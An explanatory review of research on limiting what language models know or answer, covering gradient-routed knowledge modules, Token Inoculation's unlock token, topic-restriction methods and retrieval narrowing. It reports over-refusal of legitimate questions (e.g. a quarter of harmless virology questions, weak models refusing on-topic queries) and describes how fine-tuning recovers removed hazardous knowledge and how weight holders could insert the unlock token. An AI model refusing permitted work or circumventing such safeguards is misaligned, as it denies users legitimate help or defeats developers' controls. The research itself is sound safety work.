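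Three settings determine how training treats each batch of text. One of these, the auxiliary factor, sets how often training draws on a topic's texts. A factor of 3 gives them about three times their natural share, which helps when the topic is rare.

A text on a sensitive topic always updates that topic's module. The auxiliary spread is the probability that it also updates the core and the other shared parameters. If the spread is 0.5, about half of the virology batches update only the virology module, and the rest also update the shared parameters.

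The core robustness is the probability that the model trains on a general text with one randomly chosen module switched on. That module then also learns from the text. Without this step, a module would never be trained on general text and could disrupt the model's handling of it when switched on.

A developer can ablate a module by setting $m_i$ to 0 when the model is used, or by deleting the module from the model file before release. The developer can also set $m_i$ between 0 and 1. Roland and colleagues found that gradually raising $m_i$ from 0 to 1 steadily improved predictions on the module's topic without affecting predictions on general text.

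### How the compute ratio works

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. The compute ratio is the fraction of an unrestricted model's training after which it had reached the restricted model's loss on a subject. During the unrestricted model's training, they measure its loss on each subject about 100 times and fit a smooth curve to the measurements:

$$L_i(s)=A_i\,(s+s_{0,i})^{-\alpha_i}$$

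This gives the loss on subject *i* after *s* training steps, with *A*, $s_0$ and α fitted separately for each subject. Running the curve backwards, written $L_i^{-1}$, gives the number of steps needed to reach a particular loss. The compute ratio of a model *M* is then

$$\mathrm{CR}(M,i)=\frac{L_i^{-1}(\text{loss of } M \text{ on } i)}{L_i^{-1}(\text{final loss of the unrestricted model on } i)}$$

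In an invented example, *A* = 30, $s_0$ = 0 and α = 0.25, and the unrestricted model trains for 10,000 steps. Its final loss is 30 ÷ 10,000^0.25 = 3.0. If a restricted model has a loss of 3.6 on the same subject, the unrestricted model reached that loss after (30 ÷ 3.6)⁴, or about 4,823 steps. The compute ratio is therefore 4,823 ÷ 10,000, or about 0.48. A loss of 3.2 would give a ratio of about 0.77, and any loss below 3.0 would give a ratio above 1.

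Even a model that never saw a topic scores well above 0 on it, because much of any text is ordinary language that a model can predict without knowing the subject. A ratio of 0.77 on a removed topic therefore doesn't mean that the model kept 77% of its knowledge of that topic. The best comparison is with a model trained on filtered data. The ratios also can't be compared with the compute penalties for SGTM, which come from different texts and from a curve fitted across models of four sizes.

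Letting sensitive texts teach the core makes the whole model better, including at the subjects that the developer wants to remove. When Roland and colleagues raised the auxiliary spread from 0 to 1 in small models trained on stories, the ratio rose from 0.90 to 0.97 on general stories, from 0.88 to 1.04 on topics whose modules were on, and from 0.69 to 0.89 on topics whose modules were off.

Core robustness also worked best at moderate values. At 0, general stories scored 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. At 1, the core relied on the modules, and the score with all of them off fell to 0.79.

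### Removing story topics

In the main story experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 26 million parameters on about two million children's stories covering 48 topics. They made four topics removable, including alien encounters and deadlines, and treated the other 44 as general. They compared GRAM with five filtered models, one trained without any of the four removable topics and four that each kept just one of them.

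Another comparison used low-rank adapters, which are small add-on networks, one per topic. A developer first trains the main model on general text alone, then freezes it and trains the adapters. Roland and colleagues also tested DEMix and an unlearning method called MaxEnt, which trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the forbidden text. The table shows average compute ratios, where high scores are good in the first two columns and low scores are good in the last two.

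| Method | General stories | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The differences between GRAM and filtering are within the margin of error. On general stories, both methods set the model back by the equivalent of about 5% of its training. After fine-tuning on 128 stories from each removed topic, the model treated with unlearning performed almost as well on those topics as the unrestricted model, whereas the GRAM model recovered no more than the filtered models did.

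Samples of the models' writing illustrate the effect of removal. One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. With the alien module on, GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien in the yard. With the module off, it still wrote a good story, but about tiny robots working in the fields.

Roland and colleagues also varied the number of removable topics from 4 to 20, keeping their total share of the text at 20%. The score on general stories stayed at around 0.88. Scores on removed topics ranged from 0.65 to 0.74 and rose modestly as the number of topics grew, probably because each module had less text to learn from. A strict allowed-topic design would have to separate far more subjects than these 20 story topics.

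### Removing dual-use subjects

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, code and general scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens from each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, an uncommon programming language that stood in for specialised or private code. Each module had about 49 million parameters.

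GRAM, filtering and adapters performed about equally well on general, kept and removed text. On general text, they performed close to the unrestricted model, and the virology score was about 0.98 with the virology module on. Training five filtered models took five times as much compute as training one ordinary model, while GRAM provided the same five configurations with the compute for one. Fine-tuning on half a million tokens from each removed subject undid most of the unlearning but had much less effect on the other methods.

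Roland and colleagues also looked at which words became harder to predict. In a sentence about the herpes virus, switching off virology mainly affected specialist terms such as "latency" and "viral", and had almost no effect on grammar and ordinary vocabulary. They chose the sentences as illustrations, so this is only an indication of how selective the removal was.

The labels in this experiment applied to whole datasets. The virology texts were research papers from a biomedical library, whereas a web page about influenza counted as general text and was used to train the core. Switching off "virology" therefore removed what the papers added to the model's general knowledge of viruses. This helps someone asking about norovirus in a kitchen, because much of the useful knowledge is likely to be in the core. It also weakens the safety benefit, because hazardous details that appear on ordinary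 web pages would be in the core too.

Training a model on general text and then attaching a separate adapter for each subject is simpler than gradient routing and worked as well in this experiment, so gradient routing may not be necessary. Roland and colleagues point out that their experiment favoured adapters, because each subject had little text and the models went through it only once. They looked for situations in which the methods would differ and found two.

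The first was switching on several modules at once. Four modules allow 2⁴ = 16 combinations, and filtering would need a separate model for each. GRAM predicted virology equally well with only the virology module on and with all four on, although fully labelled training never switches on more than one module at a time. Adapters got worse on every subject when all of them were active. A permitted user may need virology and nuclear physics for the same question. GRAM's modules didn't interfere with each other, but the test measured each subject separately, so it didn't show whether the model can combine knowledge from several modules in one answer.

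The second was training with incomplete labels. Roland and colleagues removed the labels from half of the text and trained models with 400 million parameters. Filtering and adapters had to treat the unlabelled half as general text, including text on hazardous subjects. GRAM kept every module active for unlabelled text and let all parameters learn from it. With all four modules off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. But it scored slightly lower than filtering on general text, 0.96 compared with 0.99.

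This is the best result for GRAM, because no developer can label a whole training corpus correctly. It is less conclusive because Roland and colleagues had to change the architecture to get good performance, shrinking the core slightly and each module to an eighth of its usual size. They also removed labels at random, so every kind of virology text still had some labelled examples to start the absorption. Real classifiers make systematic mistakes, such as missing a hazardous passage in an otherwise harmless document. Roland and colleagues say they have not yet studied label errors that depend on content.

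The same experiment gives slight evidence for the counter-claim. A model trained on perfectly labelled and filtered data scored only 0.92 on general text, lower than all three methods that let some hazardous text through. Roland and colleagues think knowledge from the four subjects probably carried over to general text. That would be a surprisingly large effect for 1% of the data, and the filtered models in the 800-million-parameter experiment averaged 0.99, so this needs checking.

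### Removal in larger models

Roland and colleagues repeated the dual-use experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. They trained the larger models on more text, kept the four subjects at 1% of the general text, and measured the configuration with only virology switched on. GRAM and adapters produced results close to those of filtering at every size. As the models grew, performance on general text and virology stayed near the unrestricted model's, while performance on the three removed subjects fell further behind and recovered less after fine-tuning.

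They suspect that small models learn mostly generic language from any text, so it makes little difference if one subject is missing. Larger models learn more of what is specific to each subject, which they can't get from text on other subjects. Resistance to fine-tuning also grows with model size partly because the attacker always had half a million tokens per subject, which is a smaller fraction of what the larger models trained on.

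There is less evidence for the largest models, because Roland and colleagues trained only one model of each kind at 2 billion parameters and one at 5 billion. They attribute GRAM's unusually high virology score at 5 billion to a change in how their code combined gradients, and don't count it as an improvement.

The trend is also relative to an unrestricted model of the same size. Roland and colleagues acknowledge that, in absolute terms, larger models were still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones. The absolute level matters for preventing misuse because it determines whether the available model can help an attacker, however much better the unrestricted version would have been.

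### Removing sources instead of topics

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026), in *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, separate knowledge by source. Their design, called NULLs, has some neurons that are active for every text and a large pool of others, called sinks. The name of a source determines which sinks are active for its texts. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. In each layer, 500 neurons were always active, and each article also activated its own random selection of 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000.

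The method doesn't block any gradients. Every text changes the shared neurons, so when a fact appears in only one article, training on other articles keeps disturbing what the shared neurons have learned of it. The article's sinks are disturbed much less and learn the fact first, which leaves little error for the shared neurons to learn from. Facts that appear in many articles accumulate in the shared neurons.

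When Ghosal and colleagues withheld an article's sinks, the model lost facts found only in that article but kept facts that other articles also contained, much like a model retrained without the article. Unlearning methods damaged recall of both kinds of fact at similar rates. NULLs matched an ordinary model on four general benchmarks, averaging 56.0% against 55.5%.

Keeping facts that other sources share suits a copyright claim but not a hazardous subject, where the same dangerous fact may appear in many sources. A developer would have to group all of those sources into one before training. Ghosal and colleagues tried something close to this by sorting web text into 5,000 clusters by meaning and adding the seven Harry Potter books as one more cluster. Without the books' sinks, the model did no better on Harry Potter than one that had never seen the books, and fine-tuning restored the knowledge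 no faster. However, novels have unusually distinctive content. Handling requests that don't match a source defined in advance also remains an unsolved problem.

### From predicting text to answering questions

Almost all of this evidence concerns how well models predict text, which can't show whether a restricted model would still help someone grow a pathogen or whether it would give a restaurant owner sound advice. Shilov and colleagues explain that their models were too small for meaningful results on tests of hazardous knowledge such as WMDP. They also expect that users could supply missing information in the prompt, as users can with a filtered model.

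Roland and colleagues have not put their models through instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and they don't know whether it would strengthen or weaken the separation. Jin and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, because fine-tuning on general instructions restored much of their models' biology knowledge. But those models had originally learned biology throughout the network, so the separation may be more durable in models trained with GRAM. Roland and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that Anthropic had not applied GRAM to its production models. They expect that doing so would take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

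Roland and colleagues accept that entanglement is a more basic limit. Cloud and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They argue that a filter would have to remove a great deal of general biology to keep a model from learning about biological weapons, whereas routing could in principle isolate a smaller part. They add that removing that part may still harm whatever depends on it.

The GRAM experiments are not well suited to detecting such harm. Their general score is an average over web pages, code and scientific papers, and web pages make up 83% of the training text, so a serious loss in medicine or chemistry might barely change it. Shilov and colleagues measured neighbouring subjects separately and found a penalty of 38% there, compared with only about 5% for general knowledge.

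## Can a finished model be held to a topic?

Most companies that offer a chatbot did not train the model behind it. They can't reserve a module for virology, but they can restrict which questions the finished model answers. This changes the dispute over connections between subjects, because a restricted chatbot can use all of the model's knowledge once it accepts a question. A food-hygiene assistant that accepts the norovirus question can still draw on metallurgy to protect the steel worktops. The main risk to useful answers is that the assistant will refuse the question. These methods also do little for the precision claim, since they don't keep other subjects out of an accepted answer.

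### What each method changes

The simplest method is a system prompt, which is instructions that the company places before every user's message. Yunis and colleagues used prompts that told the model to answer only requests about, for example, sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), and to say it could not answer anything else. A system prompt changes the model's input but not its parameters, so the restriction works only as well as the model follows instructions.

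Supervised fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour through further training on example questions. The developer pairs on-topic questions with correct answers and off-topic questions with a refusal. The training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{refuse}}$$

where both parts are next-token losses and λ sets the weight of the refusals. Yunis and colleagues set λ to 1. They trained only low-rank adapters, so a developer could recover the unrestricted model by removing them.

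Preference training shows the model two responses to each question and teaches it to favour one. Here the two responses are the correct answer and a refusal, and the model learns to favour the answer for on-topic questions and the refusal for off-topic ones. Yunis and colleagues used direct preference optimisation (DPO), a version that also penalises the model for drifting too far from its original predictions. This training also changed only an adapter.

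Circuit breakers act on the model's representations instead of its words. Yunis and colleagues adapted the method from work by Zou and colleagues (2024) on dangerous requests. Let $r(x)$ be the original model's representation of a question *x* at certain layers, and $r'(x)$ the representation after training. The method minimises a weighted sum of two losses, one for on-topic questions and one for off-topic questions:

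$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{on}}=\lVert r(x)-r'(x)\rVert^2,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{off}}=\max\{0,\cos(r(x),r'(x))\}$$

The first loss keeps on-topic representations where they were. The second uses the cosine between an off-topic question's original and new representations, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Moving the representation from (1, 0) to (1, 1) still leaves a loss of 0.71, while moving it to (0, 1) brings the loss to 0. The model can't continue sensibly from the new representation and often repeats the same word. A user who strays off topic may therefore get gibberish instead of a polite refusal.

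A probe is a small classifier that takes a model's activations as input and doesn't change the model. Yunis and colleagues averaged each layer's activations over a question's tokens, joined the averages into one list, and trained a two-layer network on these lists to output "accept" or "reject". The model then answers only the accepted questions.

A relevance classifier is also separate from the model, but it takes text as input, so it works even when the company has no access to the model's activations. *A Flexible Large Language Models Guardrail Development Methodology* (2024) describes classifiers that classify a user's question as on-topic or off-topic for the system prompt. One design uses a model with only 33 million parameters to convert the prompt and the question separately into lists of numbers, then classifies the pair. The other processes them together as a single text.

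Such a classifier can also score how likely a question is to be off-topic, from 0 to 1, and the company chooses the cut-off for blocking questions. If the norovirus question scores 0.6 for a food-hygiene assistant, a cut-off of 0.5 blocks it. Raising the cut-off to 0.7 lets it through, along with every off-topic question that scores below 0.7.

### Which methods reject unfamiliar questions

Yunis and colleagues compared all of these methods except the separate relevance classifier. They used Mistral, Llama 3.1 and Granite models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The ten task categories included summarising news, detecting toxic language, writing story endings, working out the result of a described function, and answering general requests such as a recipe for lunch. A typical training set had 2,048 on-topic and 2,048 off-topic examples. They tested each model on 256 new prompts per category,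 including off-topic categories absent from its training.

System prompts alone were inadequate on all three models. The table gives results for Mistral in two experiments. In the first, six categories of classification and writing were on-topic, and the off-topic training examples came from mathematics and programming. The second swapped these roles. Both experiments also tested two off-topic categories absent from the training examples, question answering and general requests. Figures are percentages of questions rejected, which should be low for on-topic questions and high for off-topic ones.

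| Method | Writing scope: on-topic | Writing scope: unfamiliar off-topic | Maths scope: on-topic | Maths scope: unfamiliar off-topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | 10 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 1 | 28 | 0 | 52 |
| DPO | 1 | 54 | 1 | 78 |
| Circuit breakers | 10 | 79 | 16 | 96 |
| Fine-tuning, then circuit breakers | 7 | 54 | 26 | 64 |
| Probe | 19 | 91 | 4 | 93 |

Every trained method rejected at least 95% of off-topic questions from familiar categories. Questions from unfamiliar categories were much harder to reject. In the writing experiment, supervised fine-tuning rejected only 28% of them, fewer than the system prompt did alone, even though the fine-tuned model also had that prompt. It had apparently learned to refuse mathematics and programming rather than everything outside its scope. The probe rejected far more of the unfamiliar questions, but it also rejected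 19% of legitimate ones. These figures are averages over categories, and results often differed widely between categories.

In the writing experiment, fine-tuning also raised the score for on-topic answers from 0.25 to 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is weak evidence for the precision claim, because the training included correct answers to the same kinds of task. Yunis and colleagues also call the score a rough proxy. For most tasks, it is based on how much an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer.

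The ranking depended heavily on how varied the off-topic training examples were. Yunis and colleagues increased the number of off-topic categories while keeping the total at 2,048 examples. With few categories, circuit breakers rejected unfamiliar questions better than supervised fine-tuning did. With more categories, fine-tuning did much better and circuit breakers tended to do worse. The probe did well throughout, though it sometimes refused on-topic questions. The pattern varied by task, and DPO was also strong with few categories when summarisation was the permitted task.

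This is probably because a model trained to refuse only one kind of question can succeed by recognising that kind, whereas refusals covering many kinds make it easier to learn what the permitted topic looks like. The variety of examples mattered more than their number, since most methods worked well with as few as 128. Yunis and colleagues recommend fine-tuning or a probe over circuit breakers whenever varied examples are available, because small changes in the length of training can greatly affect how well circuit breakers perform.

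This makes the allowed-topic design less attractive, because a company has to do more than describe its own purpose. To train the restriction reliably, it also needs a broad sample of examples from outside that purpose.

Delcourt and colleagues found a similar order in a smaller test on Llama 3.2 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters. The permitted topic was exam questions in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. Prompts enforced the limit poorly and often made the model less accurate. Fine-tuning lowered accuracy on other subjects only modestly. Probes distinguished permitted from forbidden questions with over 90% accuracy at the best layers and did little harm to permitted answers. However, the unrestricted models scored only 33% and 48% on the permitted subjects, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

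### How well models follow a written scope

In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2026) tested system prompts on larger models and more realistic assistants. They wrote prompts for 21 assistants, such as one for banking support and one for booking medical appointments. Each prompt listed permitted and forbidden behaviour and included a standard refusal and sample replies. Each assistant received 50 on-topic questions and 3,351 off-topic ones from the MMLU exam. The table shows English results for some of the 26 models, in percent.

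| Model | On-topic questions accepted | Off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8 | 95.1 |
| GPT-5 | 99.1 | 98.4 |
| Qwen-3 (235B) | 99.1 | 99.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8 | 99.9 |
| Mistral (24B) | 73.1 | 99.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 64.8 | 97.6 |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6 | 69.7 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | 99.5 | 25.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9 | 7.9 |

The best models kept to their scope almost perfectly without any training for it, so the poor results for prompts on small models don't carry over to large ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. But the test was easy, because an astronomy exam question is obviously out of place in a conversation about bank cards. When Lei and colleagues disguised off-topic questions as on-topic ones, most models refused far fewer of them.

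Weaker models failed in two ways. Llama-3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku answered most off-topic questions, while Mistral and GPT-4o mini refused more than a quarter of the legitimate ones. Longer prompts could reduce off-topic answers but also make a model refuse more legitimate questions. When Lei and colleagues gave Mistral the whole system prompt instead of only its opening part, its refusals of off-topic questions rose from 89% to nearly all, but its acceptance of on-topic questions fell from 91% to 72%. The same change worked better for Llama-3.3, whose refusals of off-topic questions rose from 18% to 71% while its acceptance of on-topic questions fell only from 99.5% to 96.3%.

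A reminder after the user's question, telling the model to go back to the system prompt, had equally mixed effects. It raised Llama-3.3's refusals of off-topic questions from 70% to 98%, while barely reducing its acceptance of on-topic ones. But it lowered Gemma-3 (27B)'s acceptance of on-topic questions from 74% to 37%.

Lei and colleagues conclude that models which write out their reasoning before answering are worse at refusing off-topic questions, but their results are mixed. Five Qwen-3 models that can run with reasoning on or off all refused less often with it on; the 32-billion-parameter version's refusal rate fell from 97% to 38%. But the separately trained reasoning versions of two other Qwen-3 models refused more often than the ordinary versions. How a model was trained to reason may matter more than reasoning itself.

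Lei and colleagues fine-tuned two models on 2,000 questions from ten assistants, half of them off-topic, and both models became worse at refusing off-topic questions. Gemma-3's refusal rate fell from 94% to 54%, and that of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 fell from 60% to 3%. The models had to learn to apply whatever scope a prompt described, which is probably much harder than learning one fixed scope, as Yunis and colleagues' models did. This difference may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

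### A token that unlocks hazardous answers

All these experiments used an allowed-topic design. *Mark, Don't Erase* (Lee, Han and Yun, 2026) presents a blocked-topic method called Token Inoculation. It teaches a model to refuse hazardous questions unless a reserved token, a special vocabulary entry that only the operator's software should insert, comes just before its answer. As with GRAM, one model could then serve both vetted virologists and the general public.

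The method starts with a finished model and adds two rounds of training. In the first, the model reads 10,000 general documents and 5,000 biology documents that contain hazardous material. Lee and colleagues score each sentence in the biology documents by how much more its wording resembles laboratory manipulation than clinical medicine. They place the token before the roughly 40% of sentences that score above a threshold.

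In the second round, the model trains on 2,000 hazardous multiple-choice questions with the token before each answer. It also trains on 500 of the same questions without the token, where the correct response is a refusal. About 7,000 ordinary examples make up the rest of the training data. The loss excludes the token, so the model never learns to write it. Both rounds change the model's parameters, but they are meant to keep the hazardous knowledge and make its use depend on the token.

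Lee and colleagues tested this on five models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. For the largest Qwen2.5 model, they compared answers with and without the token. The figures are percentages:

| Questions | Correct with token | Correct without token | Refused without token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology (WMDP) | 80.4 | 10.1 | 86.3 |
| General biology | 84.9 | 66.4 | 20.4 |
| Virology | 53.6 | 45.2 | 25.3 |
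| Subjects outside science | 89.1 | 89.2 | 0.1 |

The switch works well on hazardous questions and does no measurable harm to answers outside science, but it substantially impairs answers in nearby biology. Without the token, the model refused a fifth of general biology questions and a quarter of virology questions, even though these came from an ordinary exam. Lee and colleagues tested two other model families this way, Llama 3.1 and Phi-4, which refused between 13% and 25% of the questions in these two subjects.

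Ordinary refusal training did much more damage than Token Inoculation. Lee and colleagues trained a version with the same refusals but without the hazardous answers. In a different prompt format, it refused 97 of 166 virology questions, compared with 33 for Token Inoculation. It averaged 47.9% on biology, virology and subjects outside science, compared with 74.2% for Token Inoculation and 79.7% for the original model. Ordinary refusal training's results varied greatly between runs, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

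The pattern was similar when models wrote their own answers. Without the token, the Token Inoculation model refused 88% of hazardous questions, and AI judges found practically useful hazardous detail in 6.9% of its responses, compared with 45% for the original model. It refused 30% of virology questions, but the share it answered correctly fell only from 34.3% to 29.5%. The original model would evidently have got many of the refused questions wrong, so a small drop in accuracy can hide many refusals.

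Lee and colleagues argue that a model refuses more precisely when it contains more knowledge of the hazardous subject. They measure precision as selectivity, which is 1 minus the ratio of the refusal rate on harmless questions to the refusal rate on hazardous ones. For virology in the table above, selectivity is 1 − 25.3/86.3, or about 0.71. A model that refused both kinds equally often would score 0.

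To test the argument, they varied the share of correct answers in the token-marked training questions from 30% to 100%. Across 24 training runs, models that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be more selective, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.54. If this holds more widely, removing hazardous knowledge also removes some of what a model needs to tell dangerous questions from harmless ones.

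Token Inoculation protects only models that the operator keeps on its own servers. Typing the token into a question did not unlock hazardous answers, but someone with the model's weights could put the token wherever they liked. To move the line between hazardous and harmless biology, an operator has to mark the text and train the model again.

### Questions that lie half inside the scope

It is unclear whether a food-hygiene assistant should answer the kitchen question, because norovirus belongs to its topic but the corrosion of steel may not. The formal definition that Yunis and colleagues use has no category for partly relevant questions. It divides all possible queries into relevant ones, which the model must answer, and irrelevant ones, which it must reject.

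A probe or relevance classifier makes a single decision about the whole question before the model writes anything. The restaurant owner therefore gets either a full answer, including the metallurgy, or no answer. A company that wanted the model to answer only part of the question would need additional software to split it.

A fine-tuned model writes its own response, so it could in principle answer one half of a mixed question and decline the other. But in experiments by Yunis and colleagues, the training examples for supervised fine-tuning and DPO were all either complete answers or complete refusals. The effect of circuit breakers is harder to predict. The model might keep enough of the question's original representation to answer normally, or it might produce garbled text.

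Only a system prompt can state a rule for mixed questions in words. Lei and colleagues' banking prompt tells the model to discard off-topic requests bundled with banking questions. This is sensible when the two requests are unrelated, but a model that applied the same rule to the kitchen question could recommend bleach without warning that it can corrode steel.

None of these three studies tested mixed questions. Yunis and colleagues came closest when they permitted a single task, such as summarising news, and rejected closely related ones, such as other kinds of summarising, but each prompt was still clearly either permitted or off-topic. Every trained method handled this well when the off-topic training examples included the related tasks. Otherwise, only circuit breakers and the probe did.

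Delcourt and colleagues sorted their questions by exam subject. Lei and colleagues replaced any question meant to be on-topic unless all three of their annotators agreed that it was, which tends to remove borderline cases. Both studies' near-perfect acceptance rates therefore provide little evidence about questions like the one from the kitchen.

The virology results from Lee and colleagues are the closest evidence, although they too concern single-topic exam questions. The researchers mapped the model's internal representations of hazardous and ordinary virology questions, and 43% of the ordinary ones fell within the region that contained 90% of the hazardous ones. With ordinary refusal training, the model refused nearly all questions at the hazardous end of the map, harmless or not, whereas with Token Inoculation it refused about a third of the harmless questions there. The operator can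 get those answers by supplying the token, but the model will then also answer hazardous questions.

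## Does a narrower scope make answers within it more accurate?

The claim that a narrower scope makes answers more precise is about the questions a restricted model answers, so refusal rates can't test it. On-topic scores are weak evidence when the assistant also trained on correct answers, because that training may have raised the scores. "More precise" could mean that answers contain fewer factual errors, digress less, or confuse the senses of a word less often. For example, "shell" can mean the outside of an egg or a program that accepts typed commands, and a "virus" can infect people or computers.

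Large general models rarely confuse different senses of a word, so narrowing would probably prevent few such mistakes, even though a model that knew nothing about computers could hardly mistake norovirus for malware. *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) tested whether models can tell if a word has the same meaning in two contexts. With the possible senses listed in the prompt, the larger of two Llama 3 models scored 99% on "java", 98% on "bank" and 97% on "seal", but only 73% on "club". The smaller model scored 72% on "bank", so size improved accuracy on that word without any narrowing.

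Most of the remaining errors involve rare word senses, according to reviews of this research in *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (2026) and *Inspicio* (2026). A narrower scope might help, because a sense that is rare in general text can be the usual one in a laboratory. However, naming the subject in the prompt gives the model much the same hint. A word can also have several senses within a narrow topic. For example, a food-hygiene assistant may have to discuss yoghurt cultures, a culture grown from a swab and a restaurant's safety culture.

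There is less evidence about digressions, and it doesn't favour specialised models. In *Can Continual Pre-training Bridge the Performance Gap*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models further on German medical text. After this training, the models won one-to-one comparisons with a general 24-billion-parameter model about 3.5 times as often as before, but they also became wordier and sometimes mixed languages. A later step, in which the researchers merged models to restore their ability to follow instructions, may have caused these problems.

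### Irrelevant text in the prompt

The best support for the precision claim comes from experiments that add irrelevant text to a question. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) ran seven models on 11 sets of test questions under four conditions: with nothing added, with a random document, with a random earlier conversation, and with a misleading passage that another model had written to resemble the question. They checked that the additions didn't help with the answer. The table shows some of the results for Gemini 2.5 Pro, in percent.

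| Test | Nothing added | Random document | Random conversation | Misleading passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| Facts from several documents (MultihopRAG) | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |

A random document lowered the model's score on science questions by 12 points, a large effect for unrelated text. The headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, is less informative because Lee, Jo and colleagues averaged the tests with a harmonic mean, which falls steeply when any single score is close to zero. The model with that drop scored 0.8% on one test. With an ordinary average, its drop is about 45%.

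Misleading passages lowered every model's overall score the most. A topic limit would exclude few of them, because they resemble the question and so are usually on the same topic. The limit would exclude the random documents, but those mostly did less harm.

The irrelevant material in these experiments was also in the prompt, where the model processes it along with the question. Knowledge stored in the parameters doesn't add text to the prompt, so a model trained on Roman history doesn't have to process a chapter of it when someone asks about norovirus. The results are a good reason to keep irrelevant material out of prompts, or to start a new conversation when the subject changes, but they don't show that the model should know less.

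Training can also make a model less easily distracted by irrelevant text while leaving its knowledge in place. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that adding irrelevant documents to factual questions lowered scores by 30% to 40%, and that training on such questions cut the loss to 10%. In *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that training with strong distractors made models more robust on mathematical word problems, including unfamiliar kinds.

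The type of training matters, though. When Lee, Jo and colleagues fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on examples with distractors, its average score with misleading passages fell from 24.6 to 16.7. Reinforcement learning that also rewarded the model for identifying the useful information raised the score to 33.4.

### Searching only the right documents

Many chatbots use retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. A company can restrict the search to one subject without changing the model. Kovalskii, Belov and colleagues (2026) argue in *DCD* that this restriction makes answers much better, because passages from other subjects can no longer take the place of relevant ones in the prompt. In their system, a language model first chooses a broad domain, then a collection within it, and the search covers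 only that collection.

They tested a simplified version on altered documents about housing developments and claim substantial gains in accuracy. Such documents favour the idea, because a question about parking at one development could easily retrieve another's parking rules. They acknowledge that choosing the wrong domain can confine the whole search to the wrong documents. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (2026) found a similar benefit in an archive of French newspapers and parliamentary debates. Searching only newspapers markedly improved retrieval for questions that needed several of them.

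A more controlled test found no gain in accuracy. In *Efficient Federated Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation using Lightweight Routing*, Dhasade, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) divided Wikipedia into ten groups of similar articles and trained a small network to choose the relevant groups for each question. It chose about two of the ten on average. They also tested it on medical questions, where it chose about three of four medical collections. The same 8-billion-parameter model answered every question. Figures are percentages of correct answers.

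| Documents searched | General exam questions | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4 | 60.6 |
| Randomly chosen groups | 71.7 | 65.0 |
| Groups chosen as relevant | 76.1 | 65.6 |
| All groups | 77.1 | 67.0 |

Searching everything was slightly more accurate than searching only the relevant groups, although the difference on the general exam was only about 17 of 1,681 questions. On that exam, searching the wrong groups was worse than not searching at all. The main benefit of narrowing the search was speed. Narrowing probably didn't improve accuracy because, even when the system searched everything, a second program ranked the passages and kept only the best 15. Ranking already removes most irrelevant text, and because it is based on relevance to the question, it can keep a useful passage from an unexpected subject.

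*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (Lyu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports one clear case in which a narrower search gave more accurate answers. With three retrieved passages per question, a model solved 52.7% of competition mathematics problems when it searched only mathematical texts and 50.3% when it searched a mixture of 12 sources. Without retrieval, it solved 46.9%.

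The advantage disappeared as the search improved. With ten passages per question and a more exact ranking, the mixture reached 55.9%. Even with three passages, the mixture had a higher average across all subjects than any single source. The mathematical texts also helped in other fields, raising the score on social science questions from 78.7% to 80.4%.

Results in medicine are similar. *A Systematic Study of Biomedical Retrieval Pipeline Trade-offs in Performance and Efficiency* (2026) found that a combined collection beat each single one in more than 63% of comparisons. Among the single collections, textbooks worked best for exam questions and Wikipedia for specialised questions in a conversational style. In *Locally-deployed vs. cloud-based AI in healthcare*, a search limited to 18 medical textbooks lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy by 4.36% and did not significantly improve that of two other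 models.

### Specialised and general models

A fair test of narrowing would compare two models of the same size trained on the same medical text, with only one also trained on other subjects. Published comparisons rarely do this. Developers usually make a specialised model by training a general model on additional text from the field, so a higher score may come from that text rather than from the narrower scope.

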